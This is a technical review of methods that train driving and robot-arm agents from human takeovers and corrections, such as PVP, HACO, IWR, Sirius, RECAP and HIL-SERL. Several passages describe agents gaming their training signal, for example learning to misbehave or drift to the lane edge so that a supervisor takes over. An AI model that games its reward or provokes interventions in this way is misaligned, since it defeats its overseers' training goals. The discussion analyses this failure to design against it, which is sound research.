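Li and colleagues also give a theoretical limit on danger during training. It depends on the probability ε that the person's own action is unsafe and on κ, which measures how often they fail to stop an unsafe one. Their published formula is

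(ε + κ + γε²K/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ),

where K is the size of the set of actions that the person tolerates. But the steps of their proof lead to ε in the last term, not ε². With ε = κ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and K = 1, the published version allows 0.2 unsafe steps, and the corrected one allows 10. So the theorem promises much less than it seems to, though the low number of violations in the experiments still stands.

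### The same method with other supervisors

HACO did much worse in later experiments by some of the same researchers. For their study of proxy value propagation, which also learns from assigned values, Peng and colleagues trained HACO again in MetaDrive, with a person supervising by keyboard. After 40,000 steps, it succeeded in 14% of test drives, compared with 83% in the original experiments. The person drove for 48% of the steps, up from 28%. In CARLA, its success rate was 40%, lower than HG-DAgger's (47%) and Intervention Weighted Regression's (60%).

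The keyboard may partly explain the gap, since it gives a person much coarser control than a wheel. Each of these HACO results also comes from a single run, so some of the gap could be due to a different person or an unlucky start. Even so, the fall from 83% to 14% shows that the original result depended heavily on its conditions.

Peng and colleagues suggest other causes. HACO draws its actions at random from a distribution, which makes the car jitter, and people find a jittery car tiring to watch for mistakes. On a questionnaire about stress, where 5 is the most relaxed, HACO scored 2.3, the worst of four methods. But removing the randomness did not help, and success in CARLA fell from 40% to 20%, again in single runs.

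They also point out that HACO stores human and agent steps in one buffer and samples every step with equal probability, so the agent's steps can crowd out the rare and valuable human ones. This could matter late in training, when takeovers are scarce, but it is a weaker explanation for the MetaDrive result, where almost half of the buffer was human driving.

HACO also fell behind when the supervisor was a program. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) used a PPO policy as the supervisor in MetaDrive, and the paper's method completed more drives than HACO or Expert Intervention Learning. Human fatigue or coarse keyboard control therefore can't explain the result.

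HACO's objective may be another weakness. Its conservative term rewards any increase in the gap in value between the human's action and the rejected one, and without a task reward, nothing keeps the values on a realistic scale. When Peng and colleagues added the same term to their own method, the values grew very large, which made it hard to tell the executed actions from the agent's proposals. Extreme human actions, such as a sudden swerve, kept gaining value, and the agent quickly learned to copy them.

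## How does an agent learn from proxy values with no reward?

Peng and colleagues designed Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) with fixed targets, so its values cannot grow without limit as HACO's can. Whenever a person takes over, PVP trains the value network toward +B for the person's action and −B for the agent's rejected action. Apart from these two labels, the agent gets no information about the task.

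### Two labels and an update without a reward

Let a_h be the human's action in state s and a_n the action the agent proposed. The label loss is

(Q(s, a_h) − B)² + (Q(s, a_n) + B)².

Peng and colleagues set B to 1. Multiplying out the squares then gives

2 × (Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)) + Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2.

The first term is twice HACO's conservative term, and the squared terms keep the values small. Suppose the network assigns 12 to the person's action and 10 to the rejected one. HACO's term is then −2, and training can lower it further by raising the first value from 12 to 20. PVP's loss is 11² + 11² = 242, and training reduces it by moving the two values toward 1 and −1.

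Only steps under human control have labels. The temporal-difference loss, with the reward removed, spreads them to the other steps:

(Q(s, a) − γ × the highest Q(s′, a′))².

PVP stores the human's steps in one buffer and the agent's own steps in another, and it draws half of every training batch from each. Early on, with a single shared buffer, the car sometimes failed to learn to accelerate at the start of a trip, although the person had shown it several times. Those demonstrations lasted only a moment, so the buffer contained very few steps from them.

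An engineer can therefore turn an ordinary value-based algorithm into PVP by deleting the reward, adding the label loss, splitting the buffer and switching off the random exploration that tires supervisors. The rule for improving the policy stays the same. Peng and colleagues did this with TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous controls such as steering, and with DQN, which chooses from a fixed list of actions.

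An agent can't learn from a reward of −1 for rejected actions, because the temporal-difference update for a reward needs the state that followed the action, and the rejected action never ran. When Peng and colleagues used only a reward of +1 for human actions, the agent learned to misbehave all the time so that the person would stay in control. With their discount of 0.99, endless human control would have a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, whereas a PVP label is never more than 1.

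### Where the +1 goes in the lane

PVP can still assign a high value to the step that caused a takeover. In the lane example, suppose the supervisor steers only until the car is away from the edge, and the labels stay at exactly +1 and −1. At the edge, "steer back" is worth 1 and "straight" is worth −1. Going "straight" while drifting took the car to the edge, so that step's value becomes the discounted value of the best action there, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. RLIF would give the same step a reward of −1.

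The error then spreads to the centre, where "straight" gets a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. "Steer back" while drifting returns the car to the centre, so its value is only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. The car therefore repeatedly drives straight to the edge, where the supervisor rescues it.

If the supervisor keeps steering until the car is centred, "steer back" while drifting also gets a label of 1, higher than the 0.9 for "straight". The car then avoids the edge but still weaves, because at the centre "straight" has a value of 0.9 and "steer back" has 0.81. If the supervisor also drives for a while from the start of the trip, "steer back" at the centre gets a label of 1 and the car stays in its lane.

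Peng and colleagues warn only that rewards can teach an agent to seek takeovers, but PVP's update can do the same by passing high values from the human's actions back to the states before a takeover. HACO counters this with a separate cost for takeovers, which PVP lacks. Two things make the problem less harmful in PVP. Participants in the experiments were advised to drive for all of the first one or two episodes, so ordinary good driving also received +1 labels. During a takeover, the agent's proposed actions also keep receiving −1 labels, including those it proposes while the human is driving back to safety.

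TD3 adds another safeguard. It cannot compare every possible steering angle, so it uses the value of the action its own policy would choose next. As long as the policy would still go straight at the edge, "straight" while drifting is worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, which correctly discourages it. The value turns positive only after the car has learned to steer back at the edge. If the supervisor then takes over anyway and also steers back, the same action gets both labels, and the label loss is smallest at a value of 0. DQN lacks this safeguard because it uses the highest value of any next action.

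No experiment isolates the leak. The person's share of the driving fell during training, which would not happen if the agent were mainly seeking takeovers. Removing the temporal-difference loss cut success in MetaDrive from 86% to 22%, though in a single run, so the mechanism that causes the leak also produces most of the method's success.

### Sixteen minutes in Grand Theft Auto

A person, not a program, supervised every training run that used takeovers. The five participants were students in their twenties with driving licences and gaming experience. Each practised until they had completed at least ten successful episodes. The order of methods and devices was random.

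The table shows test success without a supervisor. The person's share is the percentage of training steps that the person controlled under PVP. Each HACO result comes from a single run.

| Simulator and device | Training steps | Person's share (%) | PVP success (%) | HACO success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, gamepad | 40,000 | 19 | 92 | 0 |
| MetaDrive, keyboard | 40,000 | 37 | 86 | 14 |
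| MetaDrive, steering wheel | 40,000 | 26 | 81 | 36 |
| CARLA, steering wheel | 24,000 | 28 | 73 | 40 |

People using a gamepad tend to push the stick to its limits, and HACO's unlimited values reinforce these extreme actions. A keyboard changes the steering and speed in small increments, which may explain why HACO did better with it. A wheel helped HACO more, but the 36% it reached with the wheel is still less than half of the original 83%, so the keyboard explains only part of the gap.

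PVP needed about an hour of driving in MetaDrive. TD3 with a task reward succeeded in 70% of test drives after a million steps, but crashed about 1,740 times in training, while PVP crashed 77 times. HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression crashed less often than PVP, 56 and 52 times, but they succeeded in only 5% and 47% of test drives, and the person drove more than three quarters of the steps in training.

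In Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial video game with realistic traffic, the car learned to follow its route in 16 minutes. The person drove 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to do as well. The test route differed from the two training scenes, but one new route is a modest test of generalisation.

The discrete task was MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent has to find a door, open it and reach a goal in the next room. DQN failed at this with its usual reward, which came only at the goal, while PVP succeeded. MiniGrid was also the only task in which the person could see the agent's proposed action before deciding whether to take over, because the other simulators ran too fast.

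After training, participants rated each method from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores. A high stress score means the person felt relaxed.

| Method | Follows the person's intentions | Learns the task well | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

With five participants, the difference in stress between PVP and Intervention Weighted Regression means little.

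Each part of PVP seems to matter. In CARLA, success fell from 73% to 33% when Peng and colleagues either sampled from the buffers without balancing them or discarded the agent's own steps. It fell to 20% when they made the policy random again, and to 47% when they added the simulator's task reward, perhaps because that reward did not match what the person wanted. These were single runs, so only the large differences are convincing. The scores are also somewhat optimistic because, for every method, Peng and colleagues report the best version of the agent saved during training.

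They prove a limit on how many actions the person would object to during training:

(κ + ε × ψ) / (1 − γ).

Here ε and κ are the person's error rates, as in HACO's limit, and ψ is the share of steps they control. With ε = κ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and ψ = 0.37, the limit is 0.14 discounted actions, compared with 10 under HACO's corrected formula for the same error rates. But the proof assumes the person's error rate during takeovers is no higher than the average ε, and takeovers happen at the hardest moments.

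PVP also assumes that the person can do the task, always demonstrates good behaviour and pays attention throughout. Peng and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and later methods try to relax some of them.

### Considering the cars behind

A supervisor who cares only about the learner's safety might let it brake sharply, which slows the traffic behind. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty for disturbing other drivers. It keeps HACO's conservative term, entropy bonus and cosine penalty, so it doesn't use PVP's fixed labels.

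When the car's acceleration crosses a threshold, a standard traffic model predicts how the following vehicles would respond if the car kept doing the same thing for a short time. If v is their current average speed and v′ the predicted average, the cost is

1 − exp(−(v′ − v)).

A second value network adds up these costs over time, and the policy tries to keep the total low. The printed formula probably contains an error, because it rewards the car for slowing its followers down, while Huang and colleagues say they want to discourage sudden braking. The cost is 0.63 if the followers would speed up by 1 metre per second, but −1.72 if they would slow down by the same amount.

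A single experienced driver supervised the training in MetaDrive, controlling about 7,800 of the 30,000 steps, and each run took about 65 minutes. Over three runs, HAIM-DRL succeeded in 85% of test drives and disturbed traffic at a rate of 0.023, compared with 83% and 0.038 for HACO. One table gives HAIM-DRL's disturbance rate as 0.0023, but the text and the other results support the higher number. Without the disturbance cost, the rate was 0.035 and success was still 85%, so the new cost made traffic smoother but did not make the car more successful. In CARLA, where HAIM-DRL trained for only 8,000 steps, it succeeded 38% of the time and HACO 35%.

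Huang and colleagues also repeated three of HACO's tests, in one run each, and got much the same results. The car almost never succeeded with a constant takeover penalty or no penalty, and its success rate fell to 40% when the person took over less often.

### A rule-based driver as a backup

Supervisors get tired, and some are not good drivers. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore back up the person with a rule-based driver that combines the same traffic model with a rule for changing lanes. Their method, PE-RLHF, is otherwise similar to HACO.

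When the person takes over, the system estimates the value of the person's action and of the rule-based driver's action. It carries out the person's action if its estimated value is higher by at least a small threshold, and the rule-based action otherwise. The learner treats the chosen action as the correction. For example, if a person steered left around a roadblock and then started to drift off the road, the system would let them change lanes but switch to the rule-based driver as the car neared the edge.

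Several value networks make the estimates. They learn before the main training, usually from the person's demonstrations, and their loss includes a reward, so only the learner in PE-RLHF trains without one.

Huang and colleagues prove that the combined supervisor earns at least as much reward as the rule-based driver. The guarantee depends on accurate value estimates, and a network trained on too little data could overrule a good correction. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the car that learns from the supervisor, and it doesn't help if the person never takes over.

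The guarantee is also modest, because the rule-based driver succeeded in only 31% of MetaDrive test drives. It got stuck behind broken-down vehicles and traffic cones. The table shows how much the combination improved on the rule-based driver. "Training violations" counts collisions over a whole training run.

| Method | Training violations | Violations per test drive | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
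| Rule-based driver alone | – | 0.49 | 31 |
| HACO | 36.6 | 1.45 | 82 |
| HAIM-DRL | 29.8 | 0.76 | 85 |
| PE-RLHF without the rule-based driver | 39.5 | 1.48 | 73 |
| PE-RLHF | 16.6 | 0.47 | 85 |

The main benefit is safety. PE-RLHF had less than half as many training violations as HACO, and its car overtook about twice as many vehicles in tests. The comparison with HAIM-DRL isn't quite fair, because HAIM-DRL's supervisor could make only one mistake, while the supervisors of the other human-guided methods could make up to five.

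PE-RLHF's advantage over HACO was largest with inexperienced supervisors. Huang and colleagues compared human supervisors who had at least 20 hours of practice in the simulator to others who had less than one hour. With the less experienced group, training violations rose from 37 to 166 for HACO and from 17 to 35 for PE-RLHF. A rule-based backup like PE-RLHF's seems to limit the damage from poor supervision.

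The evidence against HACO is also mixed. It succeeded in 82% and 83% of test drives in these experiments, close to its original result, but reached only 36% in Peng and colleagues' steering-wheel experiments in the same simulator.

### Learning how certain a value is

PVP teaches a car to be as cautious as its supervisor, even where bolder driving would be better. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) adds a second training phase in which the car also learns from a task reward and can improve on its supervisor.

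In the first phase, a distributional version of PVP learns from a person's takeovers. Its network predicts a bell curve for each action, with a mean Q and a spread σ, instead of a single value. The label for the person's action is a spike at +1, and the label for the rejected action is a spike at −1. For the person's action, the part of the loss that depends on the mean is

(1 − Q)² / (2σ²).

Training pulls the mean, Q, toward a label of 1 with a force of (1 − Q)/σ². If Q is 0, the force is 4 when σ is 0.5 and 1 when σ is 1, so the labels have less influence where the network is less certain. The reward-free temporal-difference loss spreads whole distributions rather than single values. *From Learning to Mastery* uses the same labels for real-world driving.

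In the second phase, the car has one policy that imitates the person and another that pursues the reward. It switches between them based on the spread of the predicted values, which indicates how far to trust each policy. Li and colleagues report that the combined method was safer and more efficient than earlier methods in simulation, and they also tested it on real roads.

The second phase brings back the reward that PVP was designed to avoid, so a badly written reward can again teach the car the wrong behavior. The safety limit for the first phase repeats the error in HACO's published limit. The policy also acts at random during training, which badly hurt PVP's performance in CARLA.

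### One takeover, several future states

PVP's labels apply only in states where the person took control. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) extends each takeover to states that the car hasn't reached yet. Every H steps, a model predicts the car's path. The person looks at this path to decide whether to take over during the next H steps, so they no longer have to guess what the agent is about to do.

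During a takeover, the model also predicts the next L states that the agent's rejected action would have led to. The algorithm records a preference for the person's action over the agent's in the current state and in each predicted one. Suppose the lane car is drifting and proposes "straight", and the supervisor steers back. With L = 1, the car learns to prefer "steer back" both while drifting and at the edge, even though it never reached the edge.

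RLIF's penalty affects the values of earlier steps, while these preferences apply to later states that a mistake would have led to. The person's action may not suit those states. A gentle turn is enough to correct a small drift, but a car about to leave the road may need a sharp one. With a large L, the agent therefore learns more from each takeover, but what it learns is less reliable and depends more on the prediction model.

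The method's developers report that it trained a driving agent in MetaDrive in 12 minutes with 1,800 demonstrations and doubled sample efficiency. PVP took about an hour in the same simulator, but the times come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

### Letting the robot ask for help

All these methods need a person to watch constantly. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the robot instead decides when the person should take over. It learns a proxy value that is high when a person would probably reject its action, so its sign is the opposite of PVP's.

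Some earlier systems asked for help when the robot was uncertain, for example when several networks disagreed. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism instead learns from the person's takeovers and keeps adjusting as the robot improves, so requests for help become rarer.

As in PVP, a temporal-difference loss without a reward spreads the values back to steps that the robot took alone. Here this is useful because the car can ask for help before it reaches the edge. Suppose the rejected action "straight" has a value of 1 at the edge. If the car would still go straight there, "straight" has a value of 0.9 one step earlier, while the car is drifting, and the car can ask for help then.

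A robot that doesn't recognise a mistake won't ask for help. Peng and colleagues gave this as their reason for letting the person decide when to take over in PVP, since someone in a self-driving car can't rely on the car to notice every danger.

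## How does weighted regression learn from corrections?

In its simplest form, weighted regression copies recorded actions, as behavioural cloning does, but gives some steps more weight than others, with the most weight on the supervisor's corrections. This form doesn't use the value network that proxy value methods depend on.

### Balancing the batches

Mandlekar and colleagues designed Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) for robot arm tasks with *bottlenecks*, where only a precise sequence of actions works. A small error while inserting a coffee pod makes it hit the rim of the holder, but the same error while moving toward the holder does little harm. People tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through, so their corrections show where the bottlenecks are and how to get past them.

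Corrections are also rare. Suppose they make up 500 of 10,000 recorded steps. Plain cloning would give them 5% of the total weight. IWR keeps them in a separate dataset and draws half of every training batch from it, so each correction step counts

9,500 / 500 = 19

times as much as any other step.

Suppose the recordings contain 20 nearly identical moments when the lane car was drifting. In 19 of them the car kept its wheel straight, and in one the supervisor turned it by 10 degrees. Cloning minimises the squared error, so it learns the average, 0.5 degrees. Giving the correction a weight of 19 raises the average to 5 degrees.

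HG-DAgger would discard the 19 other steps and learn the full 10 degrees. Mandlekar and colleagues keep them because a policy that trains without its own earlier behaviour can change a lot between rounds and make new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it. They justify this by treating the person and the policy as taking turns at one optimisation problem. The person improves the recordings by taking over, which they model as maximising

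average log return of the recorded trips − KL(recorded trips ‖ trips the current policy would make).

The policy then fits the recordings. The KL term stays small as long as most of the recorded steps are the robot's own, so discarding those steps works against keeping it small. The derivation doesn't determine how much weight a correction should get. Equal shares of the weight are a rule of thumb that worked well on the datasets tested.

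### Rods and coffee pods

Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm picked up a rod and threaded it through a ring. In the other, it put a pod into a coffee machine and closed the lid. Remote operators watched a video stream in a web browser and took over by holding down a button on a smartphone and moving the phone.

One operator supervised the threading task and three supervised the coffee task. Each started with 30 demonstrations and a policy cloned from them, then went through three rounds of supervision and retraining. A round ended when the corrections contained a third as many steps as the original demonstrations, so every method received the same amount of human work. The starting policies succeeded in 58% of threading attempts and 52% of coffee attempts. The table shows success rates after supervision, in percent.

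| Method | Threading, round 1 | Threading, round 3 | Coffee, round 1 | Coffee, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, twice as many demonstrations | – | 77 | – | 65 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| IWR without balanced batches | 76 | 75 | – | – |
| IWR | 84 | 87 | 80 | 88 |

HG-DAgger was no better than cloning on the threading task, so corrections alone did not guarantee an improvement over ordinary demonstrations.

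A better policy also collects better data, which could explain part of IWR's lead. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore trained each method on the final datasets the other methods had collected. On the coffee task, IWR reached 86% with HG-DAgger's data, while HG-DAgger reached only 72% with IWR's, so most of the difference on that task came from how the methods used the data. On the threading task, balancing the batches added 7 to 10 points on the other methods' data but only about one point on IWR's own, so the extra weight seems to matter less when the recordings are good.

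Repeated rounds of corrections helped only modestly. When a single operator collected all the corrections in one large round instead of over several rounds, threading success was about the same and coffee success was about 7 points lower. The coffee task has three bottlenecks and threading has two, and one starting policy may not reveal all the mistakes a robot can make on a longer task.

These figures are all for the best saved version of each policy, which inflates the results for every method. The robot also received the objects' exact positions rather than finding them in camera images.

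### Dropping the steps before a takeover

In the steering example, IWR learned an angle halfway between the mistake and the correction. If the 19 steps of driving straight all came just before a takeover, there is little reason to copy them. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents a system called Sirius that leaves such steps out.

Sirius sorts the data into demonstrations, ordinary robot steps, corrections and the 15 steps before each takeover. Liu and colleagues chose 15 because their operator took about two seconds, or roughly 15 robot actions, to react. Spencer and colleagues also used 15 steps for their car.

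Each group gets a target share of the training data, and the weight of a step is

weight = target share / actual share.

Corrections have a target share of one half, as in IWR, and steps before a takeover have a target share of zero. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot steps get the rest. The table shows the calculation for an example with 10,000 steps.

| Group | Steps | Weight in IWR | Weight in Sirius |
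|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Demonstrations | 1,000 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Ordinary robot steps | 8,000 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Steps before a takeover | 500 | 0.53 | 0 |

IWR puts all data except the corrections into one group, so it also halves the weight of the demonstrations. The demonstrations are valuable in early rounds, when the robot's own steps are still poor.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius with a robot arm and camera images. In simulation, the arm fitted a square nut onto a column, and in another task it inserted a hook into a tiny hole and hung a wrench on it. On the real robot, it fitted gears onto shafts and packed coffee pods into a drawer. Each task began with 30 to 80 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of deployment. In each round, the robot worked under supervision while a new policy trained on all the data so far.

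Liu and colleagues report a success rate 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot. The real-robot evidence is weaker because it comes from one training run per method and 32 trials of the version that did best in a short preliminary test. In simulation, success was highest when corrections had a share of one half. Treating any one of the special groups as ordinary robot steps lowered success.

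Sirius also outperformed IQL, a reinforcement learning algorithm that received rewards of 0.25 for corrections and −0.25 for steps before a takeover. Liu and colleagues suggest that values are hard to learn from deployment data because the supervisor always rescues the robot, so every recorded attempt ends in success.

The operator's share of the steps fell each round, and faster than with IWR. On the nut task, takeovers also became rarer and shorter. By the third round of gear insertion, the robot worked alone most of the time. But the operator still had to watch constantly. Each task also had only one operator, whose skill and tolerance for risk could affect when they took over. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the share of steps under human control is a crude measure of workload.

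Takeovers can also guide which data to keep. When Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 attempts, they got the best results by deleting those with the fewest takeovers. The policy then performed at least as well as one trained on all the attempts (more than 3,000 for the nut task), and training took half as long.

### Conditioning on advantage

Both weighting schemes depend only on who was in control and when, so they can't distinguish a good robot step from a mediocre one that the supervisor let pass. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) estimate each step's quality from what followed it. Their robot policy, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots.

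Their method, RECAP, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step costs 1, and a failure costs a large additional amount. A value network learns to predict the total from the camera images, so for an attempt that is going well, the value V is minus the number of steps left. The robot takes 50 steps a second, and the advantage of an action compares the value now with the value one second later:

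advantage = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50.

Suppose 300 steps remain. If 240 remain after one second, the robot has made 60 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, and the advantage is 10. If 270 remain, the advantage is −20.

Weighted regression would give the second action a low weight. RECAP instead keeps both actions at full weight and adds a label to the model's text input, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". After training, the robot always runs with the positive label. The cut-off between the labels varies by task, and usually about 40% of the robot's own steps count as positive. Corrections always get the positive label, whatever their estimated advantage.

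In the lane example, suppose the recordings contain 100 steps while drifting. The car steered back 30 times, always with a positive label, went straight 50 times, 5 of them positive, and stopped 20 times, never positive. With the positive label, the model steers back with probability 30/35, or 86%, and goes straight with probability 14%. Training also leaves out the label 30% of the time, so that the model learns the unlabelled behaviour too. Amin and colleagues can then sharpen the policy with

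probability proportional to π(a) × (π(a | positive) / π(a))^β.

Setting β = 1 gives the labelled policy. With β = 2, the car steers back 98% of the time. Large values of β can push a robot toward extreme movements, so Amin and colleagues mainly rely on the cut-off and use moderate values of β only where they help.

With a small table of states, the labelled policy is identical to one cloned from the positive steps alone. Any advantage over the cloned policy must therefore come from the network, which can also learn from the mediocre steps, such as how cloth or cardboard moves.

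### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues trained the model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes in a factory. The espresso data included 414 attempts without help and 429 with corrections, and the data for a varied set of laundry included 450 and 287.

On both of these tasks, the robot succeeded more than twice as many times per hour as the version trained only on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. The success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without a break. Box assembly got slower after the first round of new data, then doubled in speed after the second.

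It's not clear how much the corrections contributed, because no experiment compares RECAP with and without them. On a simpler laundry task with T-shirts and shorts, the robot learned only from its own attempts, and its speed still rose by 50% over two rounds. In another experiment, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues say that this took no corrections, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for that experiment.

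On the T-shirt task, advantage-weighted regression, which weights each step according to its estimated advantage, reached a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly than RECAP trained on the same data. The data contained no corrections, so this result is evidence against weighting by advantage but not against weighting corrections as IWR and Sirius do.

Physical Intelligence's later work relies less on corrections. In *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a small network learns by reinforcement learning to adjust the movements that a fixed large model produces, and corrections are optional. This made the most delicate stages of four tasks up to three times as fast. Half of the robot's attempts at plugging in a network cable were faster than any of the human demonstrations.

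### What copying can't fix

Like the car that copies its safety driver's emergency braking, a robot that copies corrections does not learn to avoid the situations that require them. Physical Intelligence's own summary, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle and then can't insert it. A supervisor would probably take over at the insertion, so the correction would show how to insert a badly held filter holder, not how to grasp it properly.

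RLIF would pass its penalty back from the takeover to the grasp. Weighted regression can't do this because it fits each step separately, without accounting for what the action leads to. IWR still trains the robot to copy the bad grasp, though with a low weight. Sirius gives zero weight to the 15 steps before the takeover, but the grasp may have come earlier. Zero weight also only removes an example of the action from training, which doesn't teach the robot to avoid it.

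RECAP can do better because its value network may detect a bad grasp and label it negative. But its reward includes no penalty for takeovers. If a person rescues the attempt and it succeeds, the value network learns that a bad grasp adds some time, even though it might have led to failure without help.

Regression also learns the supervisor's mistakes. In the Sirius example, a single clumsy correction step counts as much as 20 ordinary robot steps. Good corrections can also conflict. If one supervisor steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a policy that minimises squared error learns to drive straight at it. Sirius reduces this problem with a policy that can represent several distinct actions. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) raises the related concern that the person training a robot with IWR may not be an expert. Its method lets that person mark which uncorrected steps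 the robot should learn from and which it should discard.

RECAP labels every correction as positive, which Amin and colleagues note is reasonable only if the supervisor always corrects well. They add that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts correct unevenly, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. The people training the robot to fold T-shirts found it hard to give any useful corrections once it was almost as fast as they were.

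Newer systems still differ in how much they rely on the data around a takeover. *DexHiL* (2026), a system for robot hands, gives corrections extra weight and discards everything before the last takeover of an attempt, including any good steps. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) normally gives corrections the same full weight as demonstrations, but also tests a version that weights them by estimated advantage, so poor corrections can count for less. That helps only if the value estimates are more reliable than the supervisor, and Liu and colleagues found such estimates hard to learn from deployment data.

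## How do robot arms combine corrections with reinforcement learning?

Unlike weighted regression, reinforcement learning can trace a human takeover back to the mistake that made it necessary, such as a bad grip. But it usually takes far more practice than a real arm can feasibly do. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, reduces the practice needed by training on a person's demonstrations and corrections together with the robot's own attempts. Several newer methods keep its framework but use the corrections differently.

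### Half from each buffer

Like RLIF, HIL-SERL uses RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which Ball, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine introduced in 2023. Like PVP, RLPD keeps two buffers and draws half of every training batch from each. The first holds demonstrations and other earlier data, and the second holds the robot's own experience.

The split matters most when the only reward comes at the end of a successful attempt. An untrained robot almost never succeeds, so nearly all the rewarded steps are in the demonstrations. If all the data went into a single buffer, demonstrations would make up less and less of each batch as the robot practised.

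As in EGPO, the network may overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data. The policy favours those actions, and the updates spread the errors to earlier steps.

RLPD limits the errors with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size for every input. The value is a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers, h, so

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h(s, a)‖,

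where w stands for the weights and ‖·‖ for length. Since h can't grow without limit, neither can the value of an unusual action. Unlike EGPO's conservative term, layer normalisation only caps the values, which leaves the robot freer to try something new.

RLPD also trains an *ensemble* of value networks, or *critics*, that start from different random weights. Each update uses the lowest estimate from a few of them, so if the chosen critics value an action at 0.6 and 0.9, the update uses 0.6. An overestimate then affects the update only if all the chosen critics share it. Taking the lowest estimate helps because the algorithm runs many updates for each step of real practice, and a single critic could easily end up fitting its own mistakes.

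### Corrections that earn nothing

In HIL-SERL, the operator first records demonstrations and trains a success detector, a network that classifies whether the task is finished from camera images. In the simplest version, the robot receives a reward of 1 when the detector classifies the task as finished and 0 on every other step.

The detector has to be very accurate because it checks every step. If it wrongly reported success on 1% of steps, with independent errors, it would reward 63% of failed attempts that last 100 steps. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that even a detector with 95% precision after initial training can make many mistakes during practice. Their operator therefore corrects its errors with a foot pedal, and the system retrains the detector.

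HIL-SERL stores corrections in both buffers, which gives them extra weight. Suppose one buffer holds 10,000 practice steps, 1,000 of them corrections, and the other holds 2,000 demonstration steps and a copy of the corrections. In a batch of 256, drawn half from each buffer, an ordinary practice step appears 0.013 times on average and a correction 0.055 times, or about four times as often. Intervention Weighted Regression also gives corrections extra weight, but it trains the policy to imitate them, while HIL-SERL uses them as experience for reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL's policy moves toward the actions its critics value most, and discounting makes a quicker success worth more, so the robot can end up faster than the person who taught it.

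HIL-SERL gives the step before a takeover a reward of 0, like any other step before the task is complete, whereas RLIF would give it −1. An operator can therefore take over to teach the robot without it learning to avoid takeovers. In the procedure Zhao and colleagues wrote for such teaching, the operator completes the task by hand in the first three to five episodes. After that, when the robot first goes badly wrong, the operator lets it continue until time runs out, and steps in early only after seeing the same error twice in the same place. Taking over at every small mistake made training less efficient.

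HIL-SERL's success rate varies widely in other groups' experiments. It averaged 84% across five tasks in *UniIntervene++* and 58% across another five in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a robot trained with HIL-SERL never managed to hang a decorative knot on a hook. They attribute such failures to the size of the workspace. Their objects could be up to 30 centimetres away along each axis, compared with less than 10 in earlier work, and the arm could rotate freely. HIL-SERL's critics become accurate only with the robot's own experience, and a larger space takes longer to explore. All these figures come from groups proposing a replacement, who may have spent less effort tuning HIL-SERL than their own method.

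### Credit for a rescued mistake

Without a penalty for the takeover, a mistake can get credit for the operator's rescue. Suppose a clean insertion would take 20 steps and earn a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.98, the next action has a value of 0.98²⁰ = 0.67. Instead, the robot jams the peg, and the operator frees it and finishes the insertion 30 steps later. If the reward propagates back through the whole episode, the jam gets a value of 0.98³⁰ = 0.55, even though the robot would have failed on its own.

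In theory, the critic shouldn't give the robot's poor steps before a takeover credit for the operator's rescue. The update uses the value of the action the robot would take next, so a rescue should count only if the robot could perform it. But the operator takes over at that point, so the robot's action never runs, and no data correct the critic if it overestimates that action's value. Liu and colleagues compared the critics' values with the discounted reward each episode earned. On the poor steps before takeovers, HIL-SERL's values were too high on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11.

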